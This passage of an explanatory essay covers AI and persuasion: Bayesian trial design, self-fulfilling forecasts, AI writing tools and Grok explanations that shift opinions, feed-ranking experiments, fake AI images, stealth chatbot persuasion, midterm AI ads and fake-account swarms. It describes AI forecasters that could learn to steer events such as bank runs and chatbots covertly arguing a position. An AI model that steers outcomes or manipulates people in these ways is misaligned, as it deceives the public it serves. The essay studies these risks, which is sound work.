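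| 70 systems that don't work | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 systems that pass work, so a pass raises the public's belief that a system works to 0.5, and people back it. A failure lowers that belief to zero. The system wins support 60 per cent of the time, although everyone knows before the test that it has only a 30 per cent chance of working.

The trial doesn't change the public's belief on average, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 is still 0.3. Its designers gain by choosing how much each result changes that belief. People who already oppose the system can't oppose it more effectively after a failure, so the designers lose nothing by making a failure conclusive. They make a pass just convincing enough to win support, because a more convincing pass would have to happen less often.

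If the trial were more lenient and useless systems passed half the time, 35 of them would pass along with the 30 good ones. A pass would then raise belief only to 0.46, and the public would never back the system. A perfectly strict trial would win support just 30 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that people say yes when they are exactly undecided, so real campaigners would make their trial slightly stricter than the calculation suggests.

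This trial doesn't make the public's judgments any more accurate overall. With no trial, the public would reject all 100 systems and judge 70 of them correctly. With this trial, it correctly backs 30, wrongly backs 30 and correctly rejects 40, so it still judges 70 correctly. A strict trial would have led it to judge all 100 correctly.

A designer can win only so much support this way. In this example, the chance of winning support can be at most twice the chance that the system works, so a system with a 10 per cent chance of working would win support at most 20 per cent of the time. If the public already thought the system more likely than not to work, its supporters would do best to avoid a trial.

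### When the audience can't see how the test was chosen

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience knows the design of the test and hears the true result. They argue that this is roughly realistic in some settings, such as medical research, where scientists must register a trial before enrolling anyone. But people rarely look up how a trial was designed, so its effect on their opinion depends on how much they trust its organisers.

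If people wrongly assume that the trial is strict, a system's supporters can use one that every system passes. The public will then always back the system and be wrong 70 per cent of the time. The supporters can report the result truthfully, because the public's false belief is about what a pass means.

If people expect a rigged trial, they learn nothing from a pass and their belief stays at 0.3. Even an honest trial wins no support unless its organisers can prove it was honest. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, with a rational audience, a persuader can gain no more from any other way of communicating than from an openly chosen test. Secrecy therefore helps a campaign only when people trust the campaign too much.

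People often suspect interference without being sure of it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an official report that sometimes follows the announced method and otherwise contains whatever the leader wants. The audience cannot tell which. In the flood-warning case, even a perfectly strict official trial persuades people only if they put the chance of secret interference at 3/7 (about 43 per cent) or less. If they put it at 50 per cent, a pass would raise their belief that the system works to only 46 per cent. An honest council with a poor reputation could therefore lose the vote on a system that works.

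The same reasoning applies to selected news. Two reports of leaking dams are alarming to a reader who thinks the paper picked dams at random, but they mean much less if she knows that a campaign searched hundreds of inspections to find them.

### Forecasts that come true

A forecast can help cause the event it predicts (a self-fulfilling forecast) or help prevent it (a self-defeating one). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this situation its current name in machine learning. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a self-defeating forecast, in which a warning about a disease leads to drastic public health measures and then looks exaggerated.

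*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem of forecasts changing the events they predict to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast could influence events and still be right.

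Their argument is easier to see as a curve on a graph, with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100 per cent. A forecast is right wherever the curve meets the diagonal, because the two numbers are equal there. The curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it, because a probability can't be below 0 or above 100 per cent. So if people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes, the curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

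But more than one forecast may prove accurate once people react to it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, in which many customers rush to withdraw their money at once. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. In this example, if the newspaper published a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, the actual chance of a run would match it.

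If the newspaper announces a 10 per cent risk of a bank run, the risk is 10 per cent, and if it announces 90 per cent, the risk is 90 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate and honest, and the bank has the same loans and cash in either case. Whoever chooses which forecast to publish largely decides whether there will be a run.

The forecast of 60 per cent is less stable. By Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, a forecast of 50 per cent produces a risk of 47.6 per cent, while a forecast of 70 per cent produces a risk of 71.8 per cent. If the newspaper kept correcting its forecast to match the latest risk, it would end up at 10 per cent if it started below 60 and at 90 per cent if it started above 60. The first forecast can therefore determine the outcome even if every later correction is honest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same kind of cycle in machine learning,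 where developers train a model, its release changes the world, and they have to retrain it.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found a related effect in an experiment where people repeatedly played a game in which an AI supposedly predicted their choices. The system never updated its predictions, but they became more accurate because players adapted to them. Anyone who saw only the results might have thought the AI was getting better at predicting people's choices. The game was based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which the prediction affects how much money a choice brings, so players had more reason to respond to predictions than most people reading an opinion poll.

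### How a forecaster could come to steer

Rewarding forecasters only for accuracy may not stop them from pushing events one way or the other, depending on how the reward works. One common method penalizes forecasters by the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. A forecast of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if there is a run and 0.81 if there isn't. This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe, as long as the forecast can't affect the event.

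That guarantee fails when the forecast affects the event. The table uses Oesterheld and colleagues' formula to apply the squared penalty to the bank example.

| Published forecast of a run | Actual risk that results | Average penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The accurate forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent receive the same penalty, even though the bank is probably safe in one case and probably isn't in the other. A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome predictable enough to more than offset the error. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which developers use to train language models to predict text, the best forecast in this example also makes a run likely, at about 97 per cent.

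Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond one formula. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly accurate, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100 per cent. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For events with two possible outcomes, they could design scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast close to an accurate one, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that ordinary proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

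But a rule that rewarded only accurate forecasts would still leave the choice between 10 and 90 per cent open.

Perdomo views steering more favourably. In his example, the public reacts to a forecast by moving the event's probability one percentage point from the forecast towards 50. A forecaster who tries to match the outcome ends up forecasting about 50 per cent, which earns an average penalty of 0.25, the worst available. Forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent earn a penalty of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts aren't enough and that a good forecaster should use its influence, as doctors do when they predict heart disease in order to prevent it. This is a fair point about medicine, where nearly everyone agrees which outcome is better. But the scoring rule in his example doesn't account for which outcome is better, so it gives the same score whether everybody becomes ill or nobody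 does.

A forecasting program could learn to steer events without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer releases ten versions, waits a year and keeps the ones with the best records. Versions that tend to predict bank runs will cause some of those runs, which makes their forecasts more accurate, so the developer keeps them. After several rounds, the remaining program would reliably push banks into trouble, even though the developer selected only for accuracy and the program needed no goal of making banks fail.

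*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that a forecasting program comes under pressure to steer events when developers select versions or answers by how well their forecasts turn out after release. The pressure wouldn't arise if developers scored the program only on events that were over before anyone could read its forecasts. It would be weak for a program with few readers, because its forecasts would hardly affect what happened. The evidence for this danger consists of proofs and simulations, which show that selecting for accuracy can reward steering but not how often a real forecasting system would learn to steer.

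The program's influence would be hard to notice from its record. As Perdomo points out, outcomes can match a forecaster's predictions so well that it just seems to be a great predictor. If a newspaper warns that each of ten banks has a 90 per cent chance of a run, and nine of them suffer one, its readers will probably trust the next warning more, which gives it even more influence. To separate skill from influence, someone would have to withhold the forecasts for some banks at random and compare what happened to those banks with what happened to the rest.

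One proposed solution is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that this describes the wrong world, since the person asking is about to read it. He accepts that forecasts will influence people, but tries to stop the AI from choosing which self-fulfilling answer to give. His AI would report a range of probabilities set by a mathematical rule fixed in advance. If a run had a 30 per cent chance of happening without any forecast, the rule would give a range of 10 to 30 per cent, under his assumptions about how people react to ranges.

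That range leaves out the 90 per cent forecast, which would also have come true. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer, but for this bank its range would cover at least 10 to 90 per cent, which is too wide to be much use to a worried customer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests choosing among the self-fulfilling answers by explicit criteria that people can audit. It would be easy to specify in advance that a bank run is worse than no bank run, but much harder to agree on a criterion for an election forecast.

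## Where do AI systems already affect what the public sees and what happens?

For more than two years, LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, let members use a language model to improve a post before publishing it, a feature it has since dropped. X, formerly Twitter, has a button that makes its AI model, Grok, explain other people's posts, and software ranks the posts that most of its users see. Tools like these can change what the public reads even if nobody is trying to change people's minds.

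### Posts that come back slightly different

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether this kind of help changes the opinion in a post. They gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 disputed topics, and asked them to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Other software then rated the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

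On most topics, the models shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in a consistent direction, whereas random errors would have cancelled out over hundreds of posts. For example, they made texts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted opinions in the same direction, possibly because their developers had trained them on much the same internet text.

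Asking a model for its opinion doesn't reliably reveal this bias. The models wrote favourably about atheism when asked for a statement, but they tended to make other people's posts about atheism more negative.

These are measurements of text, and the rating software misjudged about 13 per cent of the original posts. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues used human readers instead in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). In their main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write.

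With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. These distortions were about half as large when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph rather than just a rating of the proposal. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they edited the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time.

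If a model exaggerated both sides equally, the public would look more divided than it is, but the average opinion on display would stay the same. The bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues found would shift that average in one direction.

Nobody had told the models in either study to favour a side or exaggerate, so the changes were unintended. They were also hard to prevent. Röttger and colleagues found that warning writers did not reliably change how often they edited or accepted the text, and that telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Training a separate model to pick less distorted drafts helped, but writers liked those drafts less. A company that wants people to keep using its writing tool therefore has a reason to leave the distortion in.

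### From edited posts to public opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied the effect of AI-edited posts on public opinion only through calculation and simulation. In their model, the AI edits people's posts before their contacts read them. People repeatedly update their opinions by averaging their original view with what they read in their contacts' posts.

Suppose average support for the new dam starts at 40 out of 100, and an AI writing tool moves every post a tenth of the way towards 70. The first edit raises the average support expressed in posts by 3 points, to 43. If residents give their original opinion a weight of 20 per cent and other people's posts 80 per cent, their average support rises to 42.4 after one round. They then write slightly more favourable posts, which the tool edits again. Support eventually settles at about 48.6, a rise of 8.6 points compared with the 3 points added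 by the first edit.

The researchers derive a formula for a population in which everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall. If *s* is the weight people give their original opinion and *p* is the fraction of the distance that the AI moves each post, the final shift is the first edit multiplied by (1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*). With *s* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.1, the multiplier is about 2.9. If residents were more stubborn and *s* were 0.6, the multiplier would be about 0.6, so the network would weaken the bias instead of amplifying it, and support would rise by only 1.9 points.

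The researchers also ran simulations on the real connections among about 80,000 Twitter users. They assumed that 60 per cent of users passed every post about abortion through Gemma, a Google model that had made such posts more favourable to abortion in the rewriting test. The average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the first edit. The 8.9 figure is the largest from many combinations of assumptions, and only the network's connections were real. The simulated users never saw outside news and always took an edited post as its author's real opinion. Homeland Security News Wire and others have nonetheless summarised the study as showing that AI tools can steer public opinion.

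### One line in Grok's instructions

Tsirtsis and colleagues built a copy of X's "Explain this post" button from the instructions that X publishes for it. They had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, five times each. Each explanation contained three statements, and another language model judged which side each of the 1,170 statements supported.

When a post favoured abortion rights, 35 per cent of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it. When a post was against abortion, most of the statements supported its position and 4 per cent opposed it.

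That gap could have arisen because posts on one side contained more claims that Grok could back up. To test this, the researchers removed X's four guidelines one at a time and had Grok explain the same posts again. The guideline that mattered called for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", where "based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional. Without it, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

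The guideline also tells Grok to remain objective and doesn't mention abortion. The audit doesn't show that anyone at X wanted this result. But a company that wanted it could get it with one sentence, and few users would read that sentence even though X publishes it.

The imbalance was measured in a copy of the feature, using posts first published in 2016. The researchers didn't test whether reading the explanations changed anyone's mind. Gemma's bias on the same topic runs in the opposite direction, so we can't assume that all AI tools push the public the same way.

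### Which posts come first

Ranking changes who sees a post without changing its words. The evidence on ranking is stronger because researchers have run field experiments on people's own feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

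An earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail. Participants installed a browser extension, which sent their feed to a language model before they saw it. The model checked each post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and marked posts that showed at least four. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into other people's. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

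People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), while those who saw more became 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers compare these shifts to about three years of change in American attitudes, but the intervals are wide and the effects could be very small. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effects lasted.

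About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, although they had agreed to the experiment. In this case the researchers did intend to change people's attitudes. Someone who controlled the platform could do the same without asking users for their consent.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the ranking that X itself used in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 active US users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either X's algorithmic one or a chronological one that showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The table shows the effect on people who had to switch feeds, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used.

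| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

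These are percentage points, and all the changes in the last column could be due to chance. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined measure of political attitudes. That would make the average person who switched more conservative than about 55 per cent of those who didn't.

Switching the algorithm off did nothing, probably because it had already changed whom people followed. It showed posts by political activists 27 per cent more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organisations 58 per cent less often. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This may explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from switching their algorithms off.

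However, participants in the *Nature* study had chosen their original feeds. The roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways that made them easier to influence. The effects also seem to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. The *Science* experiment may have affected hostility because it singled out hostile posts, while X's algorithm changed many things at once.

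Gauthier and colleagues didn't find out whether anyone at X wanted to help conservatives. The posts the algorithm selected had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so it may have been promoting whatever got a reaction. An earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. The experiment tested the algorithm as it was in 2023, and X can change it at any time.

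### Pictures of things that never happened

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a photograph spread online that seemed to show severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, but the bridge was undamaged. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), the stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

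Network Rail treated the picture like an unconfirmed phone call from a member of the public, according to the rail minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). It stops or slows trains while it checks such reports, which is sensible because a false alarm does far less harm than a train on a broken bridge. But this means that a picture can halt a railway even if everyone involved suspects a hoax. Nobody knows whether this was the aim. The law firm CMS, in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), noted two weeks later that the image's source was unverified. People suspected that AI had made it, but nobody had proved it.

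On 8 April 2026, a wolf called Neukgu escaped from a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. Within hours, a man posted an AI-generated image of the wolf trotting down a street. PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026) reports that the search team moved its operation because of the image and that it appeared at a press briefing. The image also prompted an emergency text message to residents.

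Police arrested a man for spreading an AI image of an escaped wolf, and he said he had done it "just for fun", according to The Star's *Man nabbed for spreading AI image of escaped wolf* (2026). If that is true, he was not trying to steer public opinion. Police also said the image had delayed the wolf's capture by up to nine days. Nine days can only be an upper limit, because the wolf was free for nine days in total and probably would not have been caught as soon as the image appeared.

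A fake picture may also have moved a market. In May 2023, several verified Twitter accounts, including one posing as Bloomberg News, shared an image of an explosion at the Pentagon. TRT World's *How fake image of Pentagon explosion sparked panic and a market meltdown* reports that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by 0.29 per cent and recovered once news organisations had debunked the image. One analyst thought trading software had reacted to the story. Whoever ran the false Bloomberg account clearly meant to deceive people about the source. But nobody established who made the image or why, and people again only suspected that it was made with AI.

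False reports can have larger effects than this without AI. In April 2025, posts on X claimed that Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power* (2026) describes how share prices surged, then fell back when the White House denied the claim. Image generators mainly make it easier to produce something that looks like evidence.

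All three pictures were quickly discredited once somebody checked the place they showed. That kind of check would help much less with a real event, such as the candlelit vigil below the dam. An AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as sending emails or making payments, could in principle send the invitations and pay for the candles. A reporter would then have to find out who gave the agent its goal.

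## Do AI influence campaigns work outside experiments?

The most direct evidence so far comes from an eight-week field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for stealth persuasion. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the person's existing view without revealing that it was arguing for a position. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

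Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who had the open conversation ended up closer to the AI's side than about 64 per cent of people who had only used the unmodified chatbot. For stealth persuasion the figure was about 51 per cent, where no effect would give 50. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, Kalla puts the effect at 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

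The true effect of stealth persuasion may well be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less after allowing for people's starting views. The true effect could also be three times the measured one, but that would still be far smaller than the effect of one open conversation.

### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

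The simplest explanation is that people encountered very little stealth persuasion. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may go weeks without mentioning economic policy, and will probably want a quick answer when they do, whereas the open conversation was entirely about economic policy. In laboratory experiments, chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive, but a chatbot can't fit thirty claims into a remark about someone's tax return without making the persuasion obvious.

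Concealment alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The models in the UK petition experiments also hid their purpose but still got many more people to sign. However, those models had plenty of chances to make their case during the conversations.

Timing may have mattered too. The open conversation came after a period of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade than the effect of a remark the stealth chatbot made in the second week. Because all of these factors differed at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

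Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for a chatbot people use mainly for other things. But he tested only one policy, and people may ask about politics much more often in the weeks before an election.

Even a small effect could matter if enough people used the chatbot. If an assistant had 50 million users in one country and changed the answers of 1 per cent of them, it would influence 500,000 people, and the company wouldn't have to pay to reach them. The real total would be lower for a company that favoured one side, because it would gain little from users who already agreed with it, whereas Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed.

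### The 2026 midterms

By the last weekend before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements. Their sponsors, mostly Republican, had spent over $187 million promoting them, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. In 2024, spending on such advertisements was about $50,000.

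In Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign released a video that appeared to show his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Another video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Both Democrats won, and their party won in a landslide that many polls had predicted.

These advertisements are weak evidence about how persuasive AI can be. AI made the pictures, but viewers couldn't converse with it, so the advertisements were much like any other attack advertisements. Many also showed scenes too absurd to believe, which may have led voters to see them as manipulative.

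Foreign influence operations seem to have had trouble finding readers. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts, and boosted them with over 1,000 automated accounts. OpenAI reported that an Iran-linked campaign had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025.

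Those figures measure the operations' output, not how many people they reached. AI makes posts cheaper to produce, but a post that only other fake accounts read can't persuade anyone. The operations may also have had other aims. Doppelgänger was targeting Israel and the coming French elections at the same time, and most of the Iranian articles were about relations between Iran and the US. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that such operations often try to change perceptions over time, so one election may be the wrong test of them.

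### Why the result can't measure the effect

An election result alone can't show how AI-generated advertisements affected the vote, because nobody can rerun the election without them. Suppose a candidate wins 54 per cent of the vote after her opponent spends heavily on such advertisements. They reduced her share by 2 points if she would otherwise have won 56 per cent, but they backfired if she would otherwise have won 53.

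Comparing places with and without the advertisements doesn't reliably show whether they worked, because campaigns choose where to spend. A party that advertises mostly where it is struggling will tend to lose there even if its advertisements work. Its opponents may also respond with advertisements, and two effective campaigns can cancel each other out. For the same reasons, a surprise Republican victory wouldn't have proved that the AI advertisements had worked.

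A campaign could measure its effect by leaving a random tenth of voters off its list, then surveying both groups or using public records to compare their turnout. American records show who voted but not whom they voted for, so the campaign would still need surveys to find out whether anyone had switched candidates.

### From a text message to a changed vote

Some campaigns in the midterms used AI to hold conversations with voters by text message, which is closer to what researchers tested in the laboratory. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives the software its speeches, press releases and policies, and the software texts voters and answers those who reply. At one firm, Vector Political, a second AI system checks each answer before the software sends it. Another firm, Convos.ai, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (would work to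 get the candidate elected).

Vector says it sent over 3 million messages and had more than 35,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 86 messages. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, which led to about 400 conversations.

One can estimate how many votes that might change by using a figure from the experiment on the 2024 presidential election. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, one of the experiment's senior authors, said that about one in 25 American participants switched when asked how they would vote that day. He also warned that people's intentions aren't the same as their actual votes. About a third of the experiment's effect on candidate ratings remained after a month or so. The table applies both figures to Parsi's campaign.

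| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 23,000 |
| Conversations | about 400 |
| Changed voting intentions, at one in 25 | 16 |
| Still changed about a month later, if a third of the effect lasts | about 5 |

The last two rows are guesses about voters who were not in the experiment. Many people who reply to a campaign may already support it, which would leave fewer to win over. They may also be unusually interested. Marty Santalucia of Vector says that 10 to 20 per cent of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, while the median conversation in the election experiment lasted six minutes.

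Vector trained its software in deep canvassing, a technique that relies on long, sympathetic listening. In the largest laboratory study, a model told to draw out people's views before arguing was less persuasive than one simply told to persuade. But participants in that study were already in the conversation, whereas voters can stop replying at any moment. A method that changes fewer minds per conversation could still win more votes if it keeps people talking.

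Conversations can also help a campaign without changing anyone's mind. Parsi used the software's scores to find people who strongly disagreed with him, then phoned many of them himself. His campaign told voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot, although most states didn't require this.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, consider both whether voters receive a message and whether they then accept it. In one of their experiments, some participants discussed the minimum wage, immigration or transgender rights with a chatbot for up to 500 seconds, others watched a video of a person stating their own position, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

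Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, so the experiment could test whether they accepted a message but not whether they would have paid attention to it in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues therefore included the cost of reaching people in their campaign estimates, which Simon reports as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI and $100 with traditional methods.

At those prices, a campaign with $100,000 could persuade about 1,300 to 2,100 voters with AI, compared with 1,000 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but limited, probably because campaigns still have to pay to reach people, even though AI can produce a conversation for almost nothing. It is also unclear how many voters a campaign could persuade at these prices, since the people who are easiest to reach will run out.

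The price of each changed intention also depends heavily on when one counts the changes. If each of Parsi's texts had cost 3 cents, he would have paid $690, or about $43 for each of the 16 changed intentions. If only a third of those changes lasted until voting day, he would have paid about $130 for each lasting change. The effects of traditional campaigning also fade, so a fair comparison has to measure both kinds of campaign at the same point.

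These costs help explain why the midterm result reveals so little. If the $187 million behind the AI-generated advertisements had changed votes at the traditional cost of $100 each, it would have changed about 1.9 million votes nationwide. That could have decided several close races but been hard to notice in a landslide.

A campaign can usually gain more by reaching more people than by using a better persuader. In the experiment against expert humans, AI was less than three times as persuasive as ordinary crowd workers. But everyone in that experiment had a conversation, while only about 1.7 per cent of the people Parsi texted did, a nearly sixtyfold difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a paper titled *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*.

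### The argument from missing effects

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, agrees that laboratory studies now show AI persuading people better than the best humans available. But he argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use this technology, we should see it working outside the laboratory, and he finds no evidence that it is. He thinks this is because AI can't make people listen to it, even though it can out-debate them.

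The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone would have noticed an effect. If Vector's 35,000 conversations had persuaded people at the laboratory rate, they would have changed about 1,400 voting intentions, and fewer than that would have lasted until election day. Nobody would notice 1,400 votes in a national election. So we should expect to see no effect even if AI persuades voters as well as it persuades paid participants.

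Katie Harbath, a political technology consultant and former Facebook employee, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage" with the technology. Tadepalli's evidence therefore supports the claim that AI persuasion hadn't visibly changed elections by late 2026, but the conversations may still have persuaded the people who had them.

Kalla's experiment, which appeared about a week after Tadepalli's essay, is better evidence for Tadepalli's explanation because it measured an effect directly. An open conversation still worked on people who had been using a chatbot in their ordinary lives, but eight weeks of access to them without such a conversation had almost no effect.

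Tadepalli also thinks persuasion can tell us something about AI in general. AI has advanced fastest on tasks whose answers can be checked, and he wants to know whether this progress will carry over to fuzzier work such as research. He sees persuasion as a rare fuzzy task for which we can compare test results with real-world results. But if the obstacle is getting people's attention, AI could be as persuasive as the tests suggest and still lack an audience. He could reply that winning an audience is part of the skill. Laboratory tests would then leave out the hardest part of persuasion, and the same may well be true of tests of AI's research ability.

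### Two obstacles

Simon expects several bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. He thinks it is hard to get people's attention and even harder to change a view they already hold.

The low reply rates in the midterms support his point about attention, and so do the Chinese accounts that got most of their attention from one another. For companies that already have an audience, such as social networks and the makers of popular assistants, the harder problem may be influencing people without driving them away.

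His claim about existing views is less convincing. In the largest UK study, the most persuasive chatbot had a larger estimated effect on people who initially disagreed than on participants overall. However, the small shifts in the US election experiment suggest that views on familiar candidates are harder to change. The larger problem for a campaign may be that people drift back toward their original views, as they did in the long UK follow-up.

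Simon notes that the same bottlenecks limit AI's benefits. A chatbot could talk people out of a conspiracy theory or help them stop smoking, but only if they start a conversation with it.

### Many accounts instead of one chatbot

Some warnings concern "malicious AI swarms", which are groups of AI-controlled accounts that pose as separate people and coordinate what they post. A swarm could influence people without conversing with them. Its accounts can agree with one another, tell different stories and react to the news, so a view that hardly anyone holds may seem popular. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to find because they often posted the same text many times, whereas a language model can give every account its own writing style.

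A false consensus can mislead even a careful reader, because agreement between independent people is evidence. Suppose a resident starts undecided about whether a dam is safe, and thinks each of her neighbours has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly. Each independent neighbour who calls it unsafe multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After ten, the odds are about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If the ten neighbours are in fact accounts run by one campaign, they count as no more than one opinion, and she should be at most 60 per cent sure that the dam is unsafe.

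She would have to see the accounts first, though, which is as much an obstacle for a swarm as for any other campaign. Doppelgänger's thousand automated accounts could make its posts look busier, but that doesn't mean real people read them. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations probably fail at this stage, and that they have more impact if influencers or politicians share their material.

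A swarm might do better in a small community. Forty accounts would go unnoticed in a national debate but could outnumber the real participants in a town's online forum. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, whose released comments Jaidka and Ahmed analysed, AI accounts took part in a forum for months under invented identities. But they tried to win individual arguments, so the experiment didn't test whether AI accounts could fake a consensus.

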